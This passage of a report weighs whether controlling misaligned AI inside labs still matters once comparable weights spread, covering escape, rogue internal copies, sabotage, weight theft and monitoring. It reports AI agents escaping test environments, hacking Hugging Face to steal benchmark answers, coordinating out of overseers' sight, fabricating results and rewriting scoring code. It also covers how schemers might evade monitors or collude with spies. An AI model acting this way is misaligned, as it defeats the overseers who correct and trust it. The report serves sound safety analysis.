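# Whether controlling misaligned AI inside laboratories still matters once comparable weights spread

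## What control inside a lab is for, and how weights spread

AI control is the practice of running a capable AI model under restrictions that keep it from doing serious harm even if it works against the people running it. AI companies monitor what their models do, confine them to sealed-off computing environments (sandboxes), and limit which systems and data they can access. These restrictions apply only to the copies a company runs itself. Anyone outside the company who has the same model, or one about as capable, can run it without them, and it is then no longer obvious what the company's precautions protect. That depends on what the precautions were for, what exactly has spread outside the company, and whether a person or the model itself does the harm.

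### Weights, and why nobody can recall them

A current AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights, which determine the model's output for any input. Anyone with the file and enough computers can run the model and alter it through further training (fine-tuning). Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2026), but copying the finished file costs almost nothing.

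Most leading developers keep their weights closed, which means the weights stay on the company's servers while customers send requests and get answers back. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model. People often call such models open source, though the developer usually doesn't release the training code and data. There are good reasons to release weights. A small firm can adapt the model to a minority language, a hospital can run it without sending patient data to anyone, and outside researchers can look for flaws the developer missed.

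The drawback is that release is permanent. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, then restored the old version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI has no such option with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than three million times a month from the hosting site Hugging Face. A hosting site can stop casual users by taking a file down, but anyone who has already saved it can keep running and sharing it. The developer can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it.

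Anyone who runs a model can easily switch off safeguards that sit outside it, such as filters, and further training can remove its habit of refusing harmful requests. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that users have fine-tuned to remove these refusals. They think that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make removing them tedious. The *Singapore Consensus*, a statement of research priorities from more than 100 contributors, reports that the best methods for making a model resist relearning a deleted ability withstand only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026).

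Lab-level control is even easier to lose than trained-in refusals, because none of it is in the weights. Monitors, sandboxes and permission limits are part of the company's computer systems, so copying the weights file doesn't copy them. Whoever receives the file has what this report calls an uncontrolled copy, which is an instance of a capable model that runs without lab-level control, either under a person who applies none or under nobody.

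### Misaligned models and what control does about them

A model is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developer did not intend. This can happen without anyone meaning harm, because training rewards whatever scores well. The Safety Report by Bengio and colleagues describes an experiment in which feedback on answers made models better at convincing human judges that their answers were right, but didn't make the answers right more often. In another experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

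Those failures are easy to notice and do little harm. The worrying case is scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer while appearing to cooperate. *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled*, an essay from Redwood Research, a non-profit that helped to found the field, uses the word more narrowly, for a model that chooses its actions to maximise its chance of eventually seizing power. Under either definition, a schemer is hard to detect by testing because it would behave well in the tests.

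Redwood Research distinguishes alignment, which means making sure that a model is not scheming, from control, which means making sure that it would fail if it were. It compares control to security at companies that cannot be certain that no employee is a spy, and so limit the damage one spy could do. In practice, a cheap automated monitor checks the model's actions and flags suspicious ones for human review, sandboxes and narrow permissions limit what a bad action could affect, and weaker but more trusted models handle the delicate steps. Each measure makes the system somewhat slower, more expensive or less useful, and the combined burden is called the control tax.

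A control evaluation tests the safeguards. A red team (people who play the attacker) looks for ways the model could cause an unacceptable outcome, trains the model to carry them out, and estimates how often they would succeed. The evaluators only have to measure what the model can do, which is much easier than finding out what its goals are. Catching the model in an attempt counts as a success, because the developer then knows there is a problem and has strong reason to shut the model down.

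If an evaluation put the chance of catastrophe from a scheming model below 1%, Redwood Research would guess that the real chance was 5% to 20%, because the evaluation may be wrong. Redwood also expects control to fail once models are too far ahead of the people and weaker models that check them. The method is meant for the early period, when models first become useful enough to make their successors safer. The spread of weights complicates this, because a temporary measure must either achieve its purpose before other people have equally capable models or remain useful afterwards.

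AI agents already exceed their limits. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's systems without authorisation, an incident that dominated the Senate hearing described in Liu (2026), *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, has a list of 44 incidents in which the big developers' agents did things their users had not wanted, got out of their test environments, or made up results. A count of incidents cannot establish whether any of these agents was scheming.

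### Three purposes of control

Control inside a lab has three purposes, though people often talk as if its only purpose were to keep the model from leaving the lab. The spread of weights affects the three differently.

The most familiar purpose of control inside a lab is to prevent escape. A model that copied its weights to an outside server could run there unmonitored. Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* defines a rogue deployment as any running of a model without its safety measures, whether the copy escaped, was stolen, or is running secretly inside the company. The essay argues that preventing this matters because a model would need a great many actions to cause a catastrophe, unless it were vastly smarter than people, and a monitored model would risk detection at each one. Getting one unmonitored copy running may take very few actions, and the monitors would not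 see anything that copy did afterwards.

A model can also go wrong without leaving. Preventing sabotage and the capture of power inside the company is the purpose that Redwood Research's *Prioritizing threats for AI control* puts at the top of its list. An escaped copy would probably have little computing power and no inside access. A hidden copy in the company's own datacentre might have plenty of both. If it could use, say, a quarter of the company's computers undetected and tamper with any job running on the rest, it would have de facto control of the company's core operations, including its safety research and the training of its next models. (The company does have one advantage here, which is that it knows where the datacentre is and can turn it off.)

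The scale of internal use makes this less far-fetched than it sounds. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research asked 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, to imagine perhaps 100,000 copies doing nearly all of a company's research, each about 15 times as fast as a person. By mid-2026 developers were already using their internal models throughout the organisation, even to evaluate and oversee other models, as Bengio and colleagues report in the Singapore document. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR assessed agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments. It found that they lacked the means to make those deployments highly robust, but expected robustness to grow substantially within months. The report is good evidence about these four companies, but they took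 part voluntarily, could withdraw without anyone knowing, and could redact what they liked, so it is weak evidence about others.

Control is also meant to get honest work from models. A model that never escapes or tampers with anything can still hold back effort or slip subtle errors into its work. That would be especially bad in safety research, because Redwood Research hopes to use the labour of controlled models to build a successor that is both more capable and trustworthy. Reviewers can check for this kind of sabotage more slowly than for escape attempts. An escape may take only a few actions, so the company has to block suspicious ones immediately, whereas spoiling a research programme usually takes many bad actions over a long time.

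Redwood Research ranks rogue copies inside the company first, honest work second and escape third, assuming a developer that would pause for about six months to deal with misalignment. With less political will, honest work moves to first place. If a pause of more than five years were likely, escape might overtake honest work, because an escaped model could make the pause impossible to sustain. These rankings are one researcher's judgements and aren't based on measurements. Redwood Research concedes that one more escaped copy adds less harm if the model is already open-weight or many actors have stolen it, though it would still rather have people than rogue AIs holding the copies. The spread of weights doesn't as directly reduce the harm from a rogue copy with free use of the company's datacentre.

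### How weights and abilities get out

Proliferation is the spread of a model's weights, or of equal ability, beyond the first developer. Deliberate release is the simplest route. Outside hackers or spies on the staff can also steal the weights, a careless employee can leak them, and a model that escaped would spread them too. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed public case of weight theft up to December 2025, but they doubt that AI datacentres could withstand the most sophisticated attackers. They expect the hardest fixes, such as securing the hardware supply chain, to take years.

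The other routes don't require copying the original file. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another so that it gains some of the same abilities. The developer needs only the other model's answers, which a company provides whenever it sells access. A rival can also catch up independently, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did in January 2025 when its R1 model performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several benchmarks. Stolen research secrets would speed that up. A company can guard its weights and watch for customers who collect answers in bulk, but it can't stop others from doing good research.

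What matters for control is what ends up outside, and there are three cases to keep apart.

If the same model is also running outside the company, someone can use all its capabilities without limits, and every copy has any hidden aim that training gave it. Outsiders can also study their copy for as long as they like to find weaknesses that might work against the company's guarded copies.

The model outside the lab may instead be a rival's, with equal ability but not necessarily the same aims. It could be better aligned than the lab's model or much worse, and nobody can tell which by examining the lab's model.

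If only weaker models have spread, the lab still holds the most capable model there is, and its safeguards still cover every copy of it. This is true of publicly known models in late 2026, when the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months. This report uses "lag" for the time an open-weight model takes to reach a level that a closed one has reached, and "lead" for how long the front-runner stays ahead of a given rival.

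Holders of the same weights also differ in how many copies they can run. A criminal with a stolen file and a few rented machines can run a handful, while the company runs a hundred thousand.

### Misuse and loss of control

In misuse, a person uses the model to cause harm. In loss of control, AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. The Safety Report by Bengio and colleagues names three conditions for loss of control: the system must be capable of undermining human control, it must have some propensity to do so, and people must have put it somewhere that gives it the opportunity. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Some think human extinction is plausible, while others think that no AI will ever have the necessary abilities or that monitoring would catch the attempt.

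Most of the evidence on open-weight models concerns misuse. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. This is strong evidence that people remove safeguards when they can and that some then do terrible things, but it provides little evidence about loss of control, because the models did what their users wanted. Lab-level control exists mainly for models that don't do what their users want, so figures about either problem will mislead if applied to the other.

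Misuse and misalignment can overlap. Somebody might instruct a model to undermine human control, out of malice or because they believe AI ought to be free. And a thief who runs a stolen scheming model without monitors has the same problem the company had, but is far less able to notice the scheming.

### Three answers

There are three rival answers to whether control inside the lab still matters once comparable weights spread, and one could be right about escape while another is right about honest work.

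One reason to control models inside a lab is to gain time. Control keeps the most capable models in check while only a few companies have them. This creates a preparation window, the time between a dangerous ability first appearing in a lab and its becoming available without safeguards. In that time, defenders can repair software and researchers can use the controlled models for safety work. This reason holds only if the window is long enough to be useful and somebody uses it.

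Another argument is that control lowers the total danger even after comparable weights spread. The leading companies have the most computing power and train the next generation of models, so a rogue copy inside one of them could do things that a copy on rented machines could not. If danger depends on computing power and inside access, control keeps much of its value after weights spread.

The last argument is that control only moves the danger elsewhere. The careful company bears the control tax and may fall behind, while the harm comes from whoever is least careful. How bad that would be depends on the offence-defence balance, meaning whether an ability helps attackers more than defenders. Where attackers have the advantage, a single uncontrolled copy in the wrong place could cause serious harm, however well the lab guards its own.

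## The argument that theft of the weights makes control useless, and the replies

Theft is a hard case for lab-level control, because the thief gets the model and none of the restrictions around it. In November 2024 Dan Braun, an AI safety researcher working on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a trained model), argued that theft could leave control with very little to do. When Braun raised the security of models with people in the field, they tended to agree that it was important and then add that it didn't really affect their own work. Braun thought it did, and used control as the example. The argument has four premises:

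1. Models that deliberately work against their developers are likely to be very capable in general, and could do serious harm if nothing held them back.
2. The states with the best hackers will spend heavily, in money and political capital, to steal such models or the research secrets behind them.
3. Control does nothing to stop a stolen copy from causing harm.
4. AI companies are not on course to withstand a high-priority operation by one of these states in the coming years.

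Braun concluded that control will be useful in those years only if at least one of five conditions holds.

The premises are fairly strong. The third is plainly true, and attackers already target the industry. *AISN 71 Cyberattacks and Datacenter Moratorium Bill*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, describes a wave of attacks on the software that AI developers rely on. Hackers linked to North Korea carried out one of the largest, stealing data and planting backdoors, though this falls short of stealing weights. A state would want a model more for its own use than for revenue. As Banerjee points out in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a country like Russia lacks the chips to undercut OpenAI on price, so it would rarely make money by selling public access to a stolen model. AI Lab Watch, a site that follows what AI companies do about safety, judged that neither Anthropic nor its competitors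 seemed on track to stop state-level theft by 2027.

Redwood Research's *What's worse, spies or schemers?* gives rough guesses of an 80% chance that foreign governments will try to steal the technology before AI makes human workers obsolete, and a 25% chance that scheming models will appear. If the two were independent, there would be a 20% chance of both and a 5% chance of a schemer that no government tries to steal, so a government would attempt theft in four out of five cases where a scheming model appears. The real overlap may be larger, since more capable models are both better targets and more plausible schemers. But an attempt can fail, and neither guess is based on data.

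Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow from them alone, because they leave out the copies that the company still runs. Theft increases the harm from copies outside the company, but control reduces the harm from the company's own copies whatever the thief does. Control becomes worthless only if the outside copies already cause as much harm as possible, as they would if the stolen model killed everyone. Much of the disagreement with Braun is about how likely that is.

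### When control would still help

Braun's argument wouldn't apply if scheming models turned out to be too weak to justify a major operation to steal them. The break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out after leaving their test environment to steal the answers to a benchmark, makes this hard to believe. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, this was the first publicly known case of an autonomous AI system designing and carrying out such an attack. Redwood Research's *Pioneering threat assessment and mitigation for AI systems* lists a joint investigation with METR, which found that the agents had coordinated over several days on an unsanctioned message board. Any state with a hacking service would want models that can do this. However, the agents were trying to get a better score, which is different from pursuing power over the long term. The incident is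 therefore good evidence that a badly misaligned model can be worth stealing, but weaker evidence about schemers.

Control would also keep its value if the only developers with scheming models were ones that could defeat state hackers. Braun thought that no current developer would be able to do this for at least several years. A schemer also behaves well in tests, so a developer couldn't wait to find one before improving its security. It would have to secure in advance every model that might be scheming, at considerable cost. AI Lab Watch notes that the companies' safety policies explicitly allow them to abandon such plans.

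Some of the improvements are cheap, though. The company Thinking Machines sells a service called Tinker, which lets researchers train a model that stays on someone else's servers. Redwood Research's *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control* estimates that staff at leading companies could do most of their machine-learning research through an interface like this, without direct access to dangerous weights. That would make it much harder for an employee to steal the weights, but it would do less to stop an outsider who breaks into the servers.

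Braun allowed that control research might pay off later, once developers are secure. That would require security to arrive before models become too capable for control methods to work. John Wentworth argues in *The Case Against AI Control Research* that the research is aimed only at the first AIs useful enough to transform the world and makes no attempt to generalise to more powerful ones, which makes a later payoff look even less promising. If he is right, the methods may be out of date by the time anyone can protect a model from theft. However, experience gained now should be useful to whoever builds the next system. Redwood lists, for example, a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from METR stress-tested OpenAI's internal system for monitoring misalignment.

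The most important condition is that a theft plus a breakout might be worse than a theft alone. Braun accepted this for ordinary harms but thought the point much weaker for models that could cause human extinction. That is right if the stolen copy would cause extinction, since a breakout could not then make the outcome worse, but a capable model in the hands of one government may well not cause it.

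In its ranking of threats, Redwood Research gives reasons on both sides about how much worse the breakout would make things. With few chips, an escaped model would fall behind other holders of similar models. If many rogue AIs were already competing for the money that rogue AIs can make, a newcomer couldn't pay to run many copies. On the other hand, an escaped model could ally with a government that had plenty of chips but had failed to steal the model. It could also be lethal on its own if attackers had a large enough advantage over defenders. So an escape after a theft by one state could still make things a good deal worse, while an escape after a public leak would add rather little.

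### Whether a thief would keep the model under control

Braun's last condition is that whoever steals the model also applies strong control and doesn't misuse it. The full condition seems optimistic, but a thief would have a reason to apply control, because a scheming model is dangerous to anyone who relies on it, including a spy agency. CNAS (2026), a Washington national security think tank, warns American officials that misalignment may get worse as systems become more capable. Officials in Beijing or Moscow have the same reason to worry.

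Control also makes a scheming model more useful by limiting how much it sabotages its work. In the discussion of the argument, Braun admitted to having probably underestimated how much control it takes to get good work out of a schemer. Needing more control ought to make a thief more likely to apply at least enough to contain the model, or less keen to steal it. Braun didn't want to put much weight on this hope, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research agreed that not every actor would see that control was in its interest.

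There are a few reasons a thief might not see it. The developer has the training and testing records, but the thief may have only the weights, so it could lack the evidence of scheming. A government that steals a model is probably trying to catch up, which makes any control tax harder to accept. The thief would also have to build a monitoring system or steal the developer's. Another participant in the discussion proposed that developers make this easy by publishing their control methods and code and advertising why they use them. Publication could show a scheming model what it has to get past, but it would save a government that wants to contain its stolen copy most of the work of doing so.

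*Securing AI from exfiltration* describes a scenario in which a state or company steals a model capable of improving itself, gives it plenty of computing power without suitable control, and uses it to build a superintelligence that nobody can then restrain. Self-interest is a reason not to do this, but only for a thief who understands the danger and isn't in too much of a hurry.

The second half of Braun's condition is much less plausible. Control prevents a model from acting against its operator, so a thief who applied it well would have a more reliable tool for surveillance or war. Misuse also doesn't require theft. According to a comment that Buck quotes in *Buck's Shortform*, the greater danger comes from people who are "fully authorized to misuse" the models, such as a company's chief executive or the government that takes the company over. Security and lab-level control do little to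 stop them.

### What a developer still needs from its own copies

Greenblatt answered Braun more directly, arguing that control would be useful even if a misaligned model were on a public torrent, where files are shared between users' computers and are almost impossible to take down. The developer would no longer care about preventing escape, but it would still be running the model and would want honest work from it on, say, computer security or alignment. It would also have to stop the model from gaining power inside the company, above all by running unmonitored with full permissions. Greenblatt still called the situation dismal.

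He illustrated this with a scenario in which China has stolen the model and is using it heavily. The American developer wants to go on using its own copies without disaster, though it now has less reason to worry about escape. The two sides agree to slow down and to take enough care that the model doesn't escape from either of them. The slower pace lets the developer bear the control tax for a while, and it uses a huge amount of AI labour to look for a more robust alignment method with less overhead, or to build the case for stronger cooperation. China only has to keep its copy from escaping, which doesn't require being good at control in general, and even delaying an escape would help.

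This is a scenario, not a forecast, and the agreement is the part most likely to fail. It requires two governments to limit something each can use in secret, just after one has stolen from the other's leading company. It also works only if very few actors hold the model, so a public leak would defeat the case for gaining time by agreement. Greenblatt's case for honest work would still hold.

Greenblatt did offer a route without an agreement. If the control tax is small and AI progress is slow enough anyway, the developer may finish the most important work before its rivals can train much more powerful models. But theft makes rivals faster. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* argues that if others can immediately steal an AI that greatly speeds up AI research, its developer can't give safety much priority without risking losing the race. Greenblatt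 accepted much of this, writing that without adequate security, any sizeable spending on safety would need either substantial coordination or much more aggressive US government action than he would otherwise think necessary.

The value of control after a theft therefore depends partly on what honest work the lab gets from the model. Redwood's ranking puts easily checked safety research at the top. Next come other software tasks that people can check fairly well, including security improvements and demonstrations of dangerous abilities, followed by work such as biodefence. Vague conceptual research is far down the list, because nobody could easily tell whether the model had sabotaged it. Most of the work near the top keeps its value after a theft, and some becomes more valuable. A convincing demonstration that the model is dangerous might persuade the thief to negotiate, and better biodefence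 protects people regardless of which copy of the model designs the pathogen.

Other people doubt that the work would be worth much. Wentworth argues that deliberate scheming by the first transformative AIs accounts for a small share of the total risk, so even perfect protection against it wouldn't change the odds much. *AI Control May Increase Existential Risk*, a short essay from 2025, is pessimistic about getting any useful alignment research out of scheming models. These doubts apply even without a theft, but they matter more after one, because honest work is then one of the main benefits that control still offers. If the work is no good, the remaining benefit is keeping the model from taking over the company.

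### Security as a condition of every safety method

Several people told Braun that poor security would undermine alignment research too. Even if the stolen model were perfectly aligned, the theft might immediately lead to a war fought with AI, or competition might push the model's developer to build more powerful models that it doesn't know how to align. One commenter concluded that Braun's argument also counted against working on alignment techniques.

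Braun conceded a narrower version of this argument, which covers any method that starts with a raw model and then takes real effort to operate safely. Such methods include monitoring that reads a model's internal states, and scalable oversight, in which people use AI to help check work too difficult to check unaided. A thief can leave out all of these as easily as they can leave out a sandbox.

This reply answers someone who wants to abandon control for another method with high running costs, but it isn't evidence that control does any good once a thief has the weights. Alignment keeps one advantage here, because good aims that come from training are in the weights. A thief who copies an aligned model therefore gets an aligned model, at least until he retrains it. He may use it for terrible things, but he is less likely to lose control of it. If he copies a scheming model instead, he doesn't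 get the measures its developer used to contain it, however well they worked.

The reply therefore mostly extends the problem to other safety methods. They all need good security to be fully effective, though control loses more than alignment without it. Greenblatt similarly said that security was plausibly more important than technical safety work done in advance, though probably harder to make progress on. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) includes information security among four minimum safeguards for companies whose AI agents do much of the work of AI development. Another is a robust way to detect agents that misuse the company's computers, which is a form of control. The other two are that developers should understand how their systems are trained and tested, and should quickly tell their governments about potentially catastrophic risks. It makes sense to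 ask for both security and control, because a company with excellent security could still have a rogue model in its own datacentre, and however well the company controlled that model, poor security could let somebody else steal it.

### AI labour as a way out

If weak security is the main obstacle, AI models might help strengthen it. In Redwood Research's *Access to powerful AI might make computer security radically easier*, Buck Shlegeris argues that cheap AI labour would make it practical to run a company under security rules that are too tedious for human staff. This differs from the use people usually imagine, which is AI finding and fixing flaws in software. Shlegeris concentrates on insiders because most outside attackers begin by gaining an insider's access.

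He describes four measures. An AI could read every command employees give their computers, flag the suspicious ones and block the worst until someone reviews them. It could also carry out delicate tasks itself, so that employees would describe what they needed in plain English and no longer hold permissions that a spy could abuse. It could write very detailed permission rules, giving each person access only to what their job requires. Tools for this have existed for years, but they are so annoying to configure that hardly anyone outside the military uses them. Finally, it could investigate the many automatic alarms that companies don't have the staff to follow up.

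A spy facing these measures would have little chance to practise, because the company would catch and fire them before they could make the many attempts some attacks need. Shlegeris is still very unsure whether the measures would radically reduce the overall risk. He thinks it should be possible to drastically cut the risk of insiders taking large amounts of data, but notes that the companies weren't planning to do so when he wrote.

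The models capable enough to guard the weights may be the ones the company has to guard against. Shlegeris sets this problem aside by assuming that the guards are trusted models, meaning models that aren't trying to undermine the security measures. Redwood's later comparison of spies and schemers drops this assumption. A scheming guard that recognised a spy could let the spy through, since a model trying to escape and a spy trying to steal it have a common interest. The company could test for this with sting operations, in which a fake spy approaches the model or the model appears to approach an employee. Redwood thinks these would work well because the model and the spy can't coordinate privately beforehand. They would work less well against several copies of one scheming model, which may all behave alike without coordinating. A schemer could also help spies in general by doing slightly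 poor security work everywhere. Redwood thinks heavy use of untrusted models might eliminate the risk from spies but replace it with a huge risk from schemers.

Letting the models rebuild the company's systems would be riskier still. Redwood Research's *How much novel security-critical infrastructure do you need during the singularity?* considers a company with hundreds of thousands of AI agents. The paper favors keeping them as ordinary users, with about the same permissions as a human researcher, over having them rewrite the software that controls access. But a company afraid of foreign hackers might order such a rewrite because it worries that they know of flaws in the existing code. The rewrite would remove some flaws that the hackers could use, but it might introduce others that the model could use.

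There are some ways out of this circle. Weaker models are less likely to be dangerous schemers, and they may be good enough to read logs and write permission rules. Shlegeris leaves open whether today's models could do the job if they were the most trustworthy ones the company would ever have. Another participant in the discussion of Braun's argument suggested that AI could write mathematical proofs that critical software has no flaws of a given kind. A computer can check such a proof, so the AI that wrote it doesn't have to be trusted, though people still have to make sure that the proof is about the right property.

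Timing is the harder problem, because models become useful for security work at about the time they become worth stealing. The company therefore needs good security before it has most of the labour that would provide it. Control can help close this gap by getting honest security work out of models that nobody fully trusts, but only if the weights haven't already been stolen.

### Whether control encourages dangerous models

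Braun mentioned that control might itself do harm. If it makes a dangerous model seem safe enough to run, companies may build and use models they would otherwise have left alone, which gives thieves more dangerous models to steal. Greenblatt called this a risk-compensation argument, as when people with better brakes drive faster, and said it applies to other safety strategies too. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, applies it to alignment. He argues that the fundamental danger is the power superintelligence would confer, whether or not it stays under control, and that much alignment work speeds up progress towards catastrophic abilities.

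The objection applies widely, but that doesn't make it wrong, and it applies especially to control, which exists to let a company keep using a model that may be misaligned. One reader of OpenAI's published safety principles thought they already allowed the company to keep using models it knows to be misaligned, as long as it does so in constrained settings. That reader was interpreting general wording, but control researchers openly recommend something similar. How much the objection matters depends on what the company would do without control. Control makes things worse if the company would otherwise stop using the model, but better if it would run the model anyway with fewer precautions, which seems more likely in a race.

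*AI Control May Increase Existential Risk* warns that control may prevent warning shots, which are accidents bad enough to frighten people into action but small enough to survive. The essay argues that without control, most of the AIs that control stops would have failed visibly and done moderate harm, and society would then have stopped them. With control, the failure stays inside the company, which announces that its safety systems worked as designed. A defence of the essay in the discussion below it compares control to a dam that holds back the floods that come every ten years but fails in the flood that comes every fifty. People build houses near the river because the dam makes them feel safe.

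A reply in the same discussion disputes the facts, arguing that a rogue copy running secretly in the company's datacentre, or sabotage of its research, would cause no visible accident, and that without control nobody would learn of it. In its view, only escape could produce a public warning, and it doubts that any public accident would come before it was too late to act. The Hugging Face incident counts against that doubt, because it was public, it killed no one, and the Senate held a hearing. The incident also lends some support to the essay, because the failure became a warning by getting out of the test environment. Platformer nonetheless complained that few people seemed ready to acknowledge the implications, so the effect of even a good warning is uncertain.

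The spread of weights weakens this objection considerably. Once anyone can run a comparable model, any accidents caused by uncontrolled copies will happen regardless of what a careful lab does, so the lab no longer deprives the public of a warning by preventing its own. According to the same reply, someone who values warning shots could coherently want the weights of very powerful AIs released, but this would likely lead to many deaths, and open models able to automate AI research would probably make it impossible to slow down in response to the warning.

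How much value control keeps depends on the purpose it serves and on what is outside the company:

| Purpose of control | The same weights are outside | A rival's equally capable model is outside | Only weaker models are outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing escape | Little after a public leak. More if one or two states hold the model and are trying to contain it. | Some. An escape would add a model with aims of its own, but no new level of ability. | Nearly all. |
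| Preventing sabotage and the capture of power inside the company | Most. Outsiders don't have the company's chips or inside access, though they can search their copy for weaknesses. | Most. | All. |
| Getting honest work | Most, if there is time to use the work. Competition makes the control tax harder to pay. | Most, with the same pressure on time. | All, for as long as the lead lasts. |

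## Whether the danger lies only with the most capable models

Open-weight models have so far stayed weaker than the best closed ones, and many control researchers conclude from this that open-weight models add little to the risk of losing control of AI. A careful lab would then be controlling the models where loss of control would begin. But if the researchers are wrong, people could still lose control of a weaker, unmonitored model, however well the lab controlled its own.

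### The frontier-only view

During a week at Constellation, a centre for AI safety research, in August 2024, Andrew Dickson asked several leading researchers why nearly all control work dealt with models inside labs when powerful open-weight models were already spreading. His *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models* (2025) reports that most of them were much less worried about open models. Their usual reason was that the labs' best models would stay well ahead, so loss of control would happen in a lab first and the world would have time to react before it could happen with open models.

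The view depends on four claims:

- Dangerous behaviour appears first in a lab's closed models.
- The lab tells other people about it.
- The evidence convinces those who could act.
- Releases of comparable weights then stop everywhere, by choice or by law.

Telling people about the danger, convincing them and stopping it must all happen in the lag before comparable weights spread, which was between a few months and a year when these arguments were written. Dickson largely leaves the claim about where danger first appears unchallenged and directs four objections at the other three claims.

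He doubts that a lab would report what it found. Anthropic had probably made the strongest promises about disclosure, and even these covered only summaries of tests on models it had deployed, not on models still in development. This gap matters because Redwood Research thinks a rogue copy inside the company is the worst case. The Hugging Face break-in became public, but it had an outside victim, and a rogue copy in the company's own datacentre would not.

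Dickson also sees no agreement on what would count as a serious warning. By early 2025 researchers had caught models scheming in tests and, occasionally, rewriting the code that scored them. Other researchers disputed whether this was worth worrying about, and senior politicians hardly reacted. He quotes Buck Shlegeris, who doubted that proof of misalignment would get developers to withdraw a model, having watched experts fail to agree even on what a California AI bill said. This objection also applies to closed models, because control researchers count catching a model misbehaving as a success on the expectation that the developer will respond, and the developer has to be convinced too.

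A lab that warned of the danger might stop releasing weights while its rivals continued, and a single release is enough to undo everyone else's restraint, since anyone can download it. Some rivals might continue out of conviction. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had argued that open models should be safer because more people can inspect them. Opinion in the industry has since moved further towards release. Scott Alexander's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026) describes an open letter in favour of open weights from Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Amazon, Meta and more than a hundred other companies. The signatories might change their minds after a serious accident, but the frontier-only view depends on all of them doing so quickly and together.

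Dickson's remaining objection is that governments haven't promised to step in if the labs don't stop. Much of the industry fiercely opposed California's SB 1047, which would have placed fairly modest duties on developers. A rule on open weights would also have to hold worldwide.

These objections make it hard to rely on the frontier-only view as a plan, but they don't establish that weaker open models pose a risk of loss of control. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), who work for the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and for Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open models, leave loss of control out of the list of risks in their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. They find "no substantial evidence" that releasing weights makes it worse, and say they will add it if such evidence appears.

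The absence of evidence is weaker support than it sounds. The same framework explains that developers can't see what happens to a model after people download it, so a small loss of control could easily go unreported. But the absence still provides some support, because millions of people have downloaded capable open-weight models and a large loss of control would have been hard to miss.

There is less doubt that somebody would take the risk. In April 2023 an anonymous developer built ChaosGPT, a primitive agent, and told it to destroy humanity and establish global dominance. It did no serious damage. Dickson concludes from cases like this that someone will eventually try anything people can do with an AI agent. Lab-level control assumes an operator who wants the model contained.

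### Whether controlled models could protect everyone else

In the discussion below Dickson's essay, Shlegeris replied that he studies techniques for developers who want to reduce the risk from misaligned models because nobody else would use them. He isn't predicting that all developers will use them, and he isn't sure they will. He also argued that the world is better off if some developers, preferably the more powerful ones, have controlled or aligned their models, even if other people run misaligned AIs without safeguards. He said the controlled models can defend against attacks from the uncontrolled ones and compete with them for resources and in both capabilities and safety research.

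This is a better argument than the frontier-only view because it works even if developers keep releasing weights. But it holds only if careful developers stay stronger, in ability or in computing power, for as long as the danger lasts, the offence-defence balance keeps the weaker side from doing enormous damage anyway, and people are willing to let their models handle defence. *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (Byrnes, 2022) argues that even well-behaved AIs would fail to protect the world in many scenarios, because attack may be easier than defence, people may not trust the AIs enough to let them act, and the AIs may lack resources.

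A controlled model is harder to trust to defend people than an aligned model that wants to, since the controlled model might do so only because it couldn't get away with anything else. If the uncontrolled models outside were copies of the same scheming model, the lab would be asking it to fight copies of itself. The problem is smaller while only weaker models have spread, since the lab's model has less reason to favour models that aren't copies of it.

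The competition half of Shlegeris's argument looks fairly solid, because large models need many machines. A rogue copy with ten machines won't out-research a company with a hundred thousand, or earn as much money. Tse and colleagues judge that only well-resourced groups can run and fine-tune the largest open models. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) observes that hardware limits most people who want to run a model themselves to small ones, which are typically weaker than the closed models they could rent.

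Computing power gives much less protection against a single harmful act. Another commenter on Dickson's essay noted that somebody who only wants clear instructions for a dangerous weapon, and some help when the laboratory work goes wrong, needs a trivial amount of computing power. So the defence half of the argument depends heavily on the kind of attack.

### An attack that is cheap to launch and costly to stop

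The offence-defence balance compares the resources an attacker needs to succeed with those a defender needs to stop the attack. Each kind of attack on each kind of target has its own balance, which can change with the total resources both sides commit.

In 2019, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe worked out what happens in computer security when attackers and defenders both invest more. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) explains that extra investment tends to help the attacker when both sides are spending little and the defender when both are spending a lot. This is because the attacker can use any flaw the defender has missed, but a fixed piece of software has a limited number of flaws.

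Suppose that a program has 20 flaws, that the attacker finds each one with probability *a*, and that the defender independently finds and fixes each one with probability *d*. On average the attacker ends up with 20 × *a* × (1 − *d*) usable flaws:

| Attacker finds | Defender fixes | Usable flaws on average |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1.8 |
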